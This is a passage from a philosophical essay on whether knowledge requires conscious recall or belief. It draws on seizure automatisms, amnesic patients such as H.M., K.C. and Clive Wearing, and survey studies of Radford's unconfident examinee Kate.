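Dr Z had no doubt learned his medicine consciously, as a student and on the wards, and one could reply that the attack only triggered this old training. That reply replaces the requirement that the knower recall with a requirement about how the knower acquired the knowledge. Dr Z's case cannot refute the new requirement, and people who acquire skills without later remembering that they learned them are more relevant to it. But his training could not have told him which of this patient's lungs was infected. If he found that out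 by listening, he did so during the attack.

The more serious reply is that a single agreement between two diagnoses proves little. Before the seizure, Dr Z had heard about the lung symptoms and seen that the patient looked ill, so "pneumonia" would have been a reasonable guess without any examination. A guess about which lung was affected would be right half the time, and the mother might have mentioned a pain on the left side. The second examination was not independent of the first, because he had already seen the note and may have heard what he expected. Both diagnoses were also his own, so they could share a mistake.

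Further trials could settle this. A doctor who has attacks like Dr Z's could listen to recordings of breathing, so that no patient would be at risk. The recordings would start only after an attack had begun, so nothing she noticed beforehand could help her. Other doctors would have established what was wrong with each patient and on which side. Some recordings would come from healthy people, so she couldn't do well by answering "pneumonia" every time. Someone who didn't know the correct answers would write down hers. If she guessed the side on ten recordings with disease in one lung, she would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. Comparing her score during attacks with her score between them would show how much of her skill survives a seizure.

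A high score would rule out luck, but it wouldn't show whether she was aware of the sounds.

### Penfield's pianist, walker and driver

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who treated epilepsy in Montreal, described patients who continued complicated activities during seizures, such as playing the piano, walking or driving home. Neurologists call this automatism. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) quotes Penfield's 1975 claim that such a seizure "converts the individual into a mindless automaton". Penfield thought the seizure disabled the "highest brain-mechanism", which plans and decides, but left running a "computer" that handles sensation and movement. The patient could follow habits or complete a purpose he already had, but could make few, if any, decisions without precedent. Afterwards he remembered nothing of the attack.

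These patients are further evidence that people can use what they know without being able to recall it later. A pianist can perhaps play a memorised piece without taking in anything new, but the walker made his way through a crowd and can't have learned in advance where each person would be.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle, whose Chinese Room was meant to show that programs understand nothing, accepted Penfield's description of these patients as "totally unconscious". He concluded that complex, apparently goal-directed behaviour can occur without consciousness. But the patients' actions were habitual and memorised, and lacked the flexibility and creativity of normal behaviour. Searle inferred that consciousness supplies these qualities, and that this is one of the evolutionary advantages it gave us. If the same held for machines, a machine without awareness might be competent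 at routine tasks but fail at unfamiliar ones.

Block objects that nothing in Penfield's descriptions shows that the patients had stopped having experiences. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself, from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and for the rational control of speech and action. A man who avoids obstacles in a crowd presumably sees them. If he finds his way home by turning right at a red wall, Searle gives no reason to think the wall doesn't look red to him. Penfield reports trouble with thinking, planning and making decisions, but mentions no loss of sensation, and Penfield's own theory implies that the sensory areas of the brain keep working. The patients may therefore have been inflexible because they couldn't plan or decide, whatever they were experiencing. Block argues that Searle lacks the evidence he needs to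 show that experience was missing, but doesn't claim to know what such a seizure is like.

Searle also seems to contradict himself. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, quotes another passage where Searle says that when he drives "on automatic pilot" he is still conscious of the road and the traffic, since otherwise "there would be a car crash". Yet Penfield's driver, supposedly unconscious of everything, got home. Block points out that treating the seizure as an abnormal exception would fit badly with Searle's general conclusion that routine activities don't need consciousness. According to Block, Searle has two different conditions in mind. Penfield's driver has lost experience but kept enough access to information to steer, while the imagined driver who crashes has lost both.

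Dr Z is harder for Searle to explain than the pianist. Listening to a chest is routine for a physician, but he could not have memorised the condition of a chest he had yet to examine. If he was unconscious, people can make finer judgements without consciousness than Searle's account suggests. If he was conscious, remembering nothing is poor evidence of unconsciousness, both in his case and in that of Penfield's patients. By Block's definition, he probably had access consciousness of what he heard, since it determined what he wrote and what he told the patient to do, but whether he also experienced the sounds remains open.

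Searle could still agree that Dr Z knew medicine, because on an ordinary day Dr Z could bring his medical knowledge to mind. Searle found this access to consciousness missing in Watson's file, so he can give up the demand for recall without giving up his objection to machines. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, complains that requiring such access rules out too much. Scientists explain vision and language by brain states that represent things but that nobody can bring to mind, and Searle has to say that these states don't really represent anything.

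### Responding during a seizure and remembering it afterwards

Researchers now test separately whether a patient responds during a seizure and whether she remembers it. *A machine‐learning approach for predicting impaired consciousness in absence epilepsy* uses data from the Danish Epilepsy Center on people with absence seizures, which are brief lapses with a characteristic pattern of electrical activity in the brain. When the pattern appeared on a live recording, testers said the patient's name, asked her to raise her arms or repeat a few words, or showed her objects to name. Once it had ended, they asked which of the tests, words or objects she remembered. Two reviewers then watched videos of the episodes and rated how responsive each patient had been. Some patients responded normally throughout an episode, while others did not respond at all. The tasks began only after the abnormal activity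 had started, which is the main feature a trial of Dr Z's skill would need. But the ratings of "impaired" were based on a failure to respond, which is not quite the same as a lack of awareness.

*A practical guide to the updated seizure classification 2025* describes a patient who punched, kicked and screamed for less than a minute and did not answer when people spoke to him. Afterwards he said he remembered what had happened. He had also responded to non-verbal cues during the seizure, which suggests that he couldn't answer because he had temporarily lost the use of language and could not stop moving. Under the current classification, his seizure counts as one with preserved consciousness. He is almost the reverse of Dr Z, who acted competently and remembered nothing.

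Memory of a seizure can also be partial. In transient epileptic amnesia, memory loss is the main symptom of the seizure. *The syndrome of transient epileptic amnesia* combines two series of patients, 115 in all, and about half of each series could recall something of their attacks. If their memories are genuine, these patients were aware of at least part of what was happening. Those who recalled nothing may have been unaware, or they may have been just as aware but stored no memory of it.

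People with this condition can also lose memories that they did store. In the later series, 74 per cent reported unusually rapid forgetting between attacks. The patient in *Cognitive Assessment Before an Amnesic Seizure in Transient Epileptic Amnesia Syndrome* learned a list of words and a week later could not recall any of them unaided. With help he gave seven correct words and seven that had not been on the list. During one attack, his wife saw that he was disoriented and that he kept asking questions. He seems to have noticed that something was wrong, even though he did not retain the answers.

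The best way to decide between "unconscious" and "unremembered" would be to question the patient during the attack and again afterwards. If Dr Z had described the sounds at the base of the left lung when asked what he could hear, and later forgotten the conversation, his word "unremembered" would seem right. If he had said nothing, he might still have been conscious but unable to speak. Even if he had described the sounds correctly, a sceptic could argue that he did so without experiencing them, just as he may have written the note.

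## Amnesic patients who learn skills they do not remember learning

On 1 September 1953 William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, operated on a 27-year-old man whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including the amygdala, much of the hippocampus and some of the cortex next to it. The seizures became less severe, but the patient could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. Researchers called him H.M. until his death in 2008, when they revealed his name, Henry Molaison.

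*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that H.M. once ate lunch in front of the psychologist Brenda Milner and half an hour later could not name anything he had eaten or remember having had lunch. His intelligence had not suffered. He scored 112 on an IQ test, compared with 104 before the operation, but only 67 on a memory scale. He could keep a three-digit number in mind for as long as 15 minutes by repeating it to himself, but he lost it once something else took his attention.

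Dr Z, the physician who made a diagnosis during an attack and then forgot it, had learned medicine long before. Researchers could test with H.M. whether someone can learn a skill and never remember learning it.

### Tracing a star in a mirror

Milner gave H.M. a drawing of a five-pointed star with a double outline and asked him to trace a path between the two lines. He could see the star and his hand only in a mirror, so the movements that looked right were wrong. Healthy people also keep crossing the lines at first. H.M. made ten attempts on each of three days. His times and errors both fell, and by the third day he traced the star fluently. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes his retention from day to day as excellent. Yet he did not remember doing the task before, and it did not feel familiar to him. Towards the end he remarked that he had expected it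 to be difficult and seemed to have done rather well.

Milner published this result in 1962 without comparing H.M. to healthy people, so it showed that he had learned but not that he had learned normally. In later experiments he started worse than healthy volunteers on motor tasks and was always slow, probably because years of taking an anti-epileptic drug had damaged his cerebellum, but he still improved over several days. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) tested mirror tracing in amnesic patients and in people with Alzheimer's disease. Both groups remembered little of their practice, but they learned the skill and kept it overnight as well as healthy people did. H.M. still had the skill a year later. The patients also did as well as the healthy group when tracing a different pattern, so they had learned more than the movements for one drawing.

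The finding also holds for other patients and another task. *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, by Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, compared 28 amnesic patients with 66 healthy people. Fifteen of the patients had damage to the inner temporal lobe, and 13 had damage to the basal forebrain. The task was rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a spot on a turning disc. All 28 patients learned it normally.

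Practice did not help H.M. with everything. His mother said he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving. When he felt his way through a maze with a stylus, he got faster with practice but kept making as many wrong turns. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, found that he could learn a maze only if it had so few turns that he could hold the whole sequence in mind, and even then only extremely slowly. Practice seems to have improved how he moved the stylus much more than his choice of where to move it.

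H.M. could also be wrong about how he had just done something. In a card-sorting test in 1962, he had to work out from the examiner's responses whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the correct rule changed each time he got ten in a row right. He completed all six stages, but at the end he assumed that he had sorted by one principle throughout. Milner and colleagues suggest that his amnesia may have helped him, because he quickly forgot a rule that had stopped working. If the examiner had relied on a report test and asked him how he did it, she would have concluded that he could not adapt when the rule changed.

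### Mirror reading, letter strings and two kinds of memory

For a time researchers thought that amnesia spared only the learning of motor skills. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire showed that amnesic patients could also learn to read words printed in mirror image, which depends much more on the eye than on the hand. The patients improved as fast as healthy people. Some of them had Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of brain damage that usually follows years of heavy drinking. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* notes that they still had the skill after 13 weeks. But the same review finds that people with Korsakoff's syndrome usually learn skills more slowly than healthy people, especially on puzzles that require planning.

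Cohen and Squire subtitled their paper "dissociation of knowing how and knowing that", using Ryle's terms. They argued that the brain keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate, since amnesia damages knowing that and spares knowing how.

In 1992 Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Squire tested amnesic patients on a task further from bodily skill, learning an artificial grammar. An artificial grammar is a set of rules about which letters may follow which, and a string such as "vttvtrm" is grammatical if it obeys them. *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* explains how such an experiment works. People first memorise a set of grammatical strings without knowing that there are any rules. The experimenter then tells them that the order of the letters followed rules, without saying what the rules are, and asks them to sort new strings by whether they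 fit. Healthy people usually do better than chance but can say almost nothing about the rules. The amnesic patients sorted new strings about as well as healthy people, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

Some psychologists doubt that the patients learned the grammar in one memory store while losing the examples from another. According to exemplar models, people classify a new item by comparing it with stored examples, so classification and recognition use the same memories. A patient with imprecise memories of the examples might still tell roughly which new items resemble them, while failing to tell an old item from a similar new one. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* discusses this idea in connection with a related task, in which amnesic patients sorted patterns of dots normally but recognised them poorly. Exemplar models can explain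 recognition that is worse than classification, but they have more difficulty explaining a patient who recognises nothing and still classifies above chance. However, the two tests also differed in ways unrelated to memory systems. For the recognition test, people studied five random patterns eight times each, whereas for the classification test they studied variations on a single pattern. Someone who remembered nothing might also notice during the classification test that many of the patterns looked alike, and so learn the category from the test itself.

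This dispute is about how many memory systems people have. On either view, the patients used something they had kept from training to get new cases right, but they could not say which strings they had been trained on.

Squire calls the kind of memory that H.M. lost "declarative", and defines it as conscious knowledge of facts and events. It depends on the inner temporal lobe, at least while memories are new. "Nondeclarative" memory is a collective name for the kinds of memory that amnesia spares, including skills, habits, conditioned responses, emotional learning and priming. Priming is a change in how someone responds to something because they recently encountered it. For example, someone who has just read "episode" becomes more likely to complete "epi-" as "episode" rather than "epic". H.M. showed this effect for words he had known before his operation, even though he could not recall just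 reading them.

Squire's distinction between declarative and nondeclarative memory helps explain which abilities amnesic patients keep, but it does not match the distinction between knowledge of facts and skill. Priming is a form of nondeclarative memory, yet few people would say that someone knows how to do anything because she has been primed with a word, so some nondeclarative memory is not knowledge of either kind. Squire also includes consciousness in his definition of declarative memory, so he cannot use the distinction as evidence that knowing a fact requires consciousness, and he doesn't try to.

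### Drawings and music that their makers forget

Jefferson wanted a machine that would know it had written its sonnet. D.C., another patient in Scoville and Milner's report, would have failed to meet that demand within half an hour. He had practised medicine in Chicago before he developed schizophrenia. After an operation similar to H.M.'s, he had the same pattern of memory loss and an IQ of 122. Milner asked him to draw a dog and an elephant, and half an hour later he did not recognise the drawings as his own.

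Clive Wearing was an English musicologist, conductor, tenor and pianist. In 1985 a viral infection of the brain destroyed his ability to form new memories and much of his memory of the past. He could not remember his musical education, but he could still read a score, play the piano and conduct a choir, and he did so with obvious feeling. He forgot each performance soon after it ended.

Wearing repeatedly wrote in his diary that he had just woken up properly for the first time, and he usually crossed out the earlier entries. He recognised the handwriting as his own but would not accept that he had been awake when he wrote them. The poet who finds a forgotten sonnet in her own handwriting can work out that she wrote it. Wearing had the same kind of evidence but rejected the conclusion because he was certain that he had only just become conscious. So a record of what someone has done gives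 them second-order knowledge only if they trust it, and an overwhelming feeling of certainty can prevent that.

Wearing is probably the closest human match to a composer who does not know that he wrote the piece, though he was performing music rather than composing it and had become a musician long before his illness. Unlike a machine that is unaware of what it is doing, he must have been aware of the music to follow a score and respond to singers, and he could presumably have said what he was doing if asked in the middle of a phrase. He therefore met Jefferson's demands for ability, awareness and feeling. He failed only the demand to remember afterwards, and his listeners had no reason to doubt that he knew how to play.

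### Facts without the occasions on which one learned them

A motorcycle accident in 1981 left Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known to researchers as K.C., unable to recall any event in his life as something he had lived through. Endel Tulving studied his loss of episodic memory for many years. K.C. still knew a great deal about the world and many facts about himself, such as his date of birth, the schools he had attended and the make of car he had owned. But he could not remember being at any of those schools or driving that car.

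K.C. plainly knew that he had attended those schools, so knowing a fact does not require remembering how one learned it. Most healthy people cannot remember how they learned most of the facts they know, and K.C. differed only in that he could not remember this for any fact. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) repeats Alvin Goldman's example that many people know Lincoln was President during the American Civil War but don't remember where they learned it.

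An internalist can explain K.C.'s knowledge with little change to their view. K.C. could reflect that the name of his school came to him clearly and that he was usually right about such things. He also seems to have had an ordinary feeling of being right. His case separates knowledge from episodic memory, but not from the rest of the sense of knowing.

H.M. may have ended up in a similar state. Soon after the operation, he described incidents from his schooldays in detail. In his seventies, his childhood memories were more like remembered facts, and he could not narrate a single event from a particular time and place. Some researchers concluded that people always need the inner temporal lobe to recall such events. Squire is cautious about that conclusion because scans from the same period showed new damage elsewhere in H.M.'s brain, and because old memories may have faded when he could not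 refresh them. Two other patients with very severe amnesia could still recollect events from their early lives.

H.M. also learned a few new facts. In 1968 Milner and colleagues showed him a half-dollar coin, and he correctly identified the head on it as President Kennedy's and said that Kennedy had been assassinated. By the time of the assassination in 1963, H.M. had been amnesic for ten years. He could not name Kennedy's successor, but reasoned that it must have been the vice-president, "because that's the law". He could also draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved to after the operation. Some of this learning may have depended on tissue that Scoville had left behind. Scoville thought he had removed about eight centimetres on each side, but scans showed that he had removed little more than five. Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014) examined the brain after H.M.'s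 death and found that a significant amount of hippocampus remained.

The patient E.P., whose damage was more extensive than H.M.'s, is a harder case. Over many weeks, researchers taught him short, invented, fact-like statements, and he slowly got better at supplying the missing word. But he was no more confident when he was right than when he was wrong, and he could not complete a sentence if a synonym replaced one of its other words. The researchers concluded that he had not learned the statements as facts. His failure with synonyms supports this conclusion better than his lack of confidence does, because someone who knows that a doctor cured a child should be able to use that information when "physician" replaces "doctor". E.P. had learned to produce certain words, but this ability was too narrow to count as knowing what the sentences meant.

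### Whether H.M. knew how to trace the star

On the usual reading of Milner's experiment, H.M. learned how to trace a star in a mirror without retaining any facts about the task. Jason Stanley, who holds that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, rejects this reading, as does the neuroscientist John Krakauer. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task. He forgot them afterwards but used them while tracing, so his performance did depend on knowledge of facts.

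Stanley and Krakauer's best evidence comes from a 2010 study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools that nobody could identify by sight. The patients handled the tools better from one day to the next, but only when someone explained each day what the tool was and how to use it. Stanley and Krakauer compare them to a tennis player who has to be reminded throughout the match what a racket is and what the point of the game is, and whom no one would call skilled. They conclude that a motor skill combines knowledge of what to do with "motor acuity", the smoother and more precise movement that comes with practice. Amnesic patients improve only in acuity, which Stanley and Krakauer liken to sharper eyesight and do not count as knowledge. On their view, H.M. lacked the skill and was not an example of knowing how without knowing that.

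Stanley and Krakauer add an argument from Aristotle, who observed that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle's clown, for example, trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but deliberately and at the right moment. They explain this by saying that skilled people know what they could do to begin an action, and that this is knowledge of a fact. An archer knows that she could start shooting by fitting an arrow to the bow. Acuity can develop without such control. In an earlier experiment by Krakauer and a colleague, healthy people adapted their movements to a distortion even when this went against what they were trying to do.

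The maze results fit this account well, since H.M. moved faster without learning where to turn. A study of Lonni Sue Johnson, an artist, violist and pilot who became severely amnesic after an illness, also fits. Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory* reprints the summary by Emma Gregory and colleagues. Johnson had forgotten many facts, even about subjects in which she was once expert, such as who painted famous works, but she still knew facts about how to do things in art, music, aviation and driving. This shows that skill and knowledge of the relevant facts can survive together, but not that either depends on the other. In *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, Toner (2014) supports Stanley and Krakauer, arguing that athletes use such knowledge to maintain and improve their skills.

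But the instructions cannot explain why H.M. got better. He heard much the same instructions on the first day as on the third, and a beginner who heard them would have traced as badly as he did at the start. He improved because of something he had kept from practice. Healthy people also need to be told what an experimenter wants, which does not show that they lack the ability. This objection has less force against the tool study, because knowing what a tool is for is part of being able to use it.

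Stanley and Krakauer's account of knowledge also makes it harder for them to deny that what H.M. retained was knowledge. They require only a state with content that can guide action, and the knower need not be able to put that content into words. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe how he fights a left-hander, but who can do it and say, "this is how you fight a southpaw". By the third day H.M. could have traced the star and said, "this is how you do it". He would have been right, and he was tracing it on purpose. They can reply that such remarks are too easy to make to prove anything, and that his intention came from the instructions while his precision came from acuity. They then need another reason to deny that the precision is a kind of knowing. Their comparison with eyesight is not decisive, because H.M. had to practise a particular task to become good at it, whereas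 people don't have to be shown how to see the slant of a line.

Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object to separating skill from knowledge of facts. They say Stanley and Krakauer have to treat the two as separate and give knowledge priority before they can argue that skill depends on knowledge of facts. A theorist who did not begin by ranking them would look for a different kind of explanation.

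The experiments show that people can get better at a task through practice they will never remember, and that in some tasks this improvement is of little use unless someone tells them the facts again. They cannot settle whether the improvement counts as "knowing how". A follower of Ryle would say it does, because H.M. acquired through practice an ability to get something right and could apply it to new cases. Stanley and Krakauer reserve the term for a state that includes knowledge of what to do. Neither side requires the learner to remember learning the skill or to explain it in words.

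H.M. was awake and attentive whenever he practised, so his case leaves open whether someone can learn without being conscious of what they are learning from. Stanley and Krakauer cite an experiment that bears more directly on this. People trained on moving dots whose common direction was too faint to notice, and afterwards they were better at detecting the direction when it was visible. Stanley and Krakauer class the result as an improvement in perception rather than a skill. A reliabilist could still say that the training gave those people knowledge, since it made their beliefs about the motion more likely to be true.

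## The examinee who thinks she is guessing

K.C. could not recall any event in his life, yet he seems to have felt sure of the facts he knew. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described an imaginary man in the opposite position. Jean is certain that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he gets many right, though each answer feels like a guess. Surprised, he concludes that he knows some English history after all. Radford agreed, and held that Jean had known when Elizabeth died even while he did not believe it.

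A. D. Woozley had made a similar point in the early 1950s. He wrote that if knowing required being sure, many candidates in oral examinations had received credit for knowledge they did not have. If examiners are right to give marks for hesitant answers, Ayer's version of the definition, which required the knower to be sure, is too strict.

*Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, 2011) contains the version of the story that philosophers now mostly discuss. Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. She is relieved to see that the last question asks for it, and waits for the answer to come to her. Then the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics and her mind goes blank. She tells herself that she will have to guess, and writes "1603", which is correct.

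### An argument against the belief condition

Kate's case gives us a short argument:

- Kate knows that Elizabeth died in 1603.
- Kate does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603.
- Therefore a person can know something without believing it.

The conclusion contradicts the belief condition, the second of the three conditions in the traditional definition of knowledge. Philosophers have argued about justification for decades, but few have questioned belief. Even Williamson, who thinks knowledge has no definition, holds that whoever knows something believes it. Most of Radford's early critics accepted his second premise, that the examinee doesn't believe the answer, but concluded from it that the examinee can't know the answer.

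In 1969 David Armstrong, who later compared knowledge to a thermometer reading, denied that the example was "one of those clear cases" that can test an analysis. He argued that philosophers should first build a theory of knowledge and belief on better evidence, then see what it implies about Jean. He also suggested that Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs, one that Elizabeth died in 1603 and another that she did not. Nearly twenty years later, Radford replied that perhaps the example was a clear case. He suspected that other philosophers missed this because they had learned the standard definition from too narrow a range of examples.

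Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel point out that an unclear case can still be evidence. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one predicts cases in which someone plainly knows something and it is unclear whether she believes it. Finding such cases would support that theory. This is a fair answer to Armstrong, but it also makes Kate a weaker objection to the traditional view, because she becomes one piece of evidence among others rather than a refutation.

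### Asking people who are not philosophers

If Radford's diagnosis was correct, people who have never studied the standard definition should be more likely to agree with him. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this on passers-by at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. Each person read one story and answered one question about it. For every story, 30 people said whether the character knew the fact in question and 30 others said whether the character believed it. Besides Kate's story, the study used four about people who have good information but don't act or think accordingly.

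| Story | Said the character knew (per cent) | Said the character believed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics in her exam and writes "1603" | 87 | 37 |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but drives towards it while absorbed in music | 67 | 50 |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as able as others, and says so, but treats them as slower | 63 | 23 |
| Jamie has just watched a film about aliens that hatch in taps, and shouts at a friend not to turn one on | 83 | 30 |
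| Tim has ample evidence of his wife's affair, but insists that she is faithful | 87 | 67 |

In groups this small, chance could explain the differences for Ben and Tim, but the other three are too large for that. If the two groups who read about Kate were alike, at least half the people in them would have said she knew the date but didn't believe it.

A possible objection is that people avoid saying "she believes it" when they could make the stronger statement that she knows it, much as they avoid saying "some of the money" when they mean all of it. Two further results count against this. When people read about a man who watches a tree fall in his garden, nearly all said yes, whether they were asked if he knew or if he believed that it had fallen. And when Kate instead wrote "1613", and so plainly didn't know the answer, only 27 per cent said that she believed it.

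When asked whether Kate thought that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent said yes, which is closer to the figure for knowing than to the figure for believing. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess". Another philosopher, Mark Phelan, repeated the survey about Kate and got similar results, except that only 50 per cent said she thought so. Forty more people answered the general question of whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes.

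Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wanted to show that Radford's opinion was not eccentric, so that philosophers who think knowledge requires belief would have to argue for that requirement instead of calling it obvious. Their survey is good enough for that purpose, and they did not claim that it could settle the matter.

### Capacity without tendency

Ryle classed "know" as a capacity verb and "believe" as a tendency verb, but he did not say that a person can have the capacity without the tendency. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say she can. Someone may know how to juggle six balls even though she drops them on most attempts. Similarly, Ben can recall that the bridge is closed even if he tends to forget it, and Juliet can act on what she has learned about athletes even though she usually doesn't. On their account, a person knows something if the information is stored and available to guide what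 she does, and she believes it only if she also uses it with some consistency.

On this account, Kate knows the date only if she wrote "1603" because of what she had learned. If the number merely popped into her head, she got the right answer by luck.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also concede that a person probably can't have the capacity without at least a little of the tendency. They therefore prefer to say that Kate clearly knows and is somewhere between believing and not believing. This would explain why Armstrong found the example unclear. It also weakens the argument's second premise, since someone who half believes a thing is not a clear case of someone who doesn't believe it.

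### A belief that panic hides

Rose and Schaffer agree that Kate knows the date, but they maintain that she also believes it dispositionally, as a person still believes things while asleep. Kate did not consciously endorse the statement that Elizabeth died in 1603. Her lack of confidence and her feeling of guessing were part of her conscious experience, so they show only that she had no conscious belief.

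Their first reason for thinking she had a dispositional belief is that she had stored the date while studying, and a minute of panic presumably didn't erase it. Their second is that, of all the years she could have written, she chose the one she had memorised, so her memory was probably guiding her answer even though she couldn't tell.

Rose and Schaffer hold that panic masked Kate's belief without removing it. One could object that if she had believed the answer, she would have agreed to it when the question came up, and she found nothing to agree to. This objection treats a disposition as a simple conditional, as many philosophers did until the early 1990s. On that account, to call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if struck. Mark Johnston's example of a well-packed glass shows the problem. The glass stays whole when struck because the packing protects it, but it is as fragile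 as ever. The packing masks its fragility, and Rose and Schaffer think panic affected Kate's belief in the same way. Her memory was in good order, but for the moment she couldn't bring its contents to mind. They expect that she could have recalled the date easily later that day.

The comparison is good, but it fits only part of what happened. The packed glass doesn't break, whereas Kate did write the right year, even though panic kept her from recognizing it as the answer. On Rose and Schaffer's view, a person shows a belief by consciously endorsing it, so Kate's belief stayed hidden. A follower of Ryle, who counts getting things right as exercising knowledge, would say that Kate showed her knowledge by answering correctly.

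Rose and Schaffer also define dispositional belief as information "available to mind", and the date was not available to Kate at that moment. They can answer that it would have been available but for the panic, just as the glass would have broken but for the packing. That is plausible for a block that lasts a minute, but it would be harder to accept for someone who never recalled the date again.

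### Changing the question

Rose and Schaffer predicted that people would say Kate believed the date if they understood "believe" in the dispositional sense. They first checked the original result by asking the same people both questions, and it held up. Of 35 people, 18 said that Kate knew the date but did not believe it, and only 10 said that she did both. They also considered whether people might be speaking from Kate's point of view, as we do when we say that medieval people "knew" the earth was flat. They asked one group whether Kate thought that she knew and thought that she believed, and most said no to both. They asked another group whether she actually knew and actually believed, and half still said that she knew without believing.

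They then tried to bring out the dispositional sense in three ways:

- They added an explanation to the question about belief, which made clear that Kate could count as believing the date if it was still stored in her memory, whether or not she could get at it. Now 61 per cent said that Kate both knew and believed.
- They gave Kate a friend, Dave, who had studied with her and was sleeping through the exam. People first said whether Dave believed that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 83 per cent said that he did. They then answered the original questions about Kate, and 47 per cent said that she both knew and believed.
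- They asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, and 55 per cent said that she both knew and was disposed to believe.

The first two changes had a similar effect on the story of Jamie and the tap. In each version, roughly 20 per cent of participants still said the character had knowledge without belief. Rose and Schaffer suspect that most of these answers were noise, because other minority answers were about as common.

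The added explanation is the weakest of these tests because it comes close to telling people what to answer. The philosopher Joshua Knobe worried that they might be adopting the definition they were given, whatever they ordinarily mean by "believe". The version with Dave is better evidence, because it added him to the story but left the question about Kate exactly as it was. But fewer than half the people who read that version gave the expected answer, and Rose and Schaffer's counts show that 12 out of 53 now said Kate neither knew nor believed. The result supports the claim that people use "believe" in more than one sense, but it doesn't show which sense belongs in a definition of knowledge. Rose and Schaffer settle that question by pointing out that people know things in their sleep, an argument that doesn't depend on survey results.

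Juliet, the prejudiced professor, needed a different treatment because her conflict is permanent, not the result of a temporary block. Earlier research had found that people are more likely to say that someone knows something if they disapprove of how she behaves. Rose and Schaffer therefore replaced Juliet with an absent-minded professor, who thinks all day that it is Saturday while she teaches her Wednesday class and keeps her Wednesday appointments. The share of people who saw knowledge without belief fell from 26 out of 42 to 12 out of 43. Rose and Schaffer attribute the fall to the absence of a moral fault, but people may also have responded to another difference between the stories. Juliet's conscious opinion is true and her behaviour conflicts with it, while the absent-minded professor behaves correctly and her conscious opinion is false.

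### Assent, and two strengths of belief

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies using stories that did not depend on panic. One is about Cassie, a border collie who barks four times when asked what 2 + 2 is. In another, Karen's parents have taught her that the earth is the centre of the universe, and she still holds that it does not go round the sun. In her physics exam she ticks "true" for the statement that it does, and she gets full marks. Of the people who read about Cassie, 28 per cent said that she knew but did not believe that 2 + 2 = 4. For Karen, 46 per cent said that she knew but did not believe that the earth goes round the sun. Nothing is preventing Cassie from bringing the sum to mind, so Murray and colleagues doubt that people meant only that she lacked a conscious belief.

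Murray and colleagues also doubt that Ryle's two kinds of verb explain their results. One possible reason is that people who say God knows that 2 + 2 = 4, but hesitate to say he believes it, surely don't think he tends to forget it. They propose instead that belief requires mental assent and knowledge does not. Such assent could be, for example, a subjective feeling of conviction. If Murray and colleagues are right, this part of the sense of knowing belongs to belief, and a person can have knowledge without it.

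Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, accept much of this but still define knowledge as including belief. They distinguish thin belief, which is only representing something as true and storing it as information, from thick belief, which adds something more, such as liking the idea, openly agreeing with it or acting to promote it. They imagine a politician who has all the facts on why aid to the poor is important but does nothing on the day of the vote. He has a thin belief that the aid is important, but perhaps not a thick one. Hume thought that a special feeling distinguishes belief from imagination, so he had thick belief in mind. Buckwalter and colleagues hold that knowledge requires only thin belief.

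This distinction is different from the one between conscious and dispositional belief, since a person can hold either a thick or a thin belief while asleep. It also explains Karen's case better than masking does, because she has the information and refuses to agree with it, and she isn't in a panic.

To test the idea, Buckwalter and colleagues gave Karen's story to 329 people in three groups. Only 11 per cent of those who read the original said that Karen believed the earth goes round the sun. A second group read a version with an added sentence, in which she tells friends that she cannot deny the evidence, and 61 per cent said she believed it. A third group read the original story but were asked whether Karen thought so "at least on some level", and 66 per cent said yes. The share who said that she knew it but did not believe it was 37 per cent with the original question and 12 per cent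 with the new one. Cassie's results moved in the same direction.

The phrase "at least on some level" makes people readier to ascribe knowledge as well as belief, which may be more than Buckwalter and colleagues wanted. When they later put it into both questions, 80 per cent said that on some level Karen knew, compared with 47 per cent who had said that she knew when the question about knowing lacked the phrase. The phrase doesn't make people say yes to everything, however. Sloan, another invented student, skips every astronomy class, picks one of five answers at random and happens to be right. Only 28 per cent said that on some level he thought his answer was right, and 17 per cent that on some level he knew it.

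Another problem with Karen's story is that some people who said she knew the earth goes round the sun may have meant only that she knew what her teacher says about it. She certainly knows that, since she ticks "true" because she remembers the lecture. Kate's case doesn't have this problem, because Kate has no rival opinion about when Elizabeth died.

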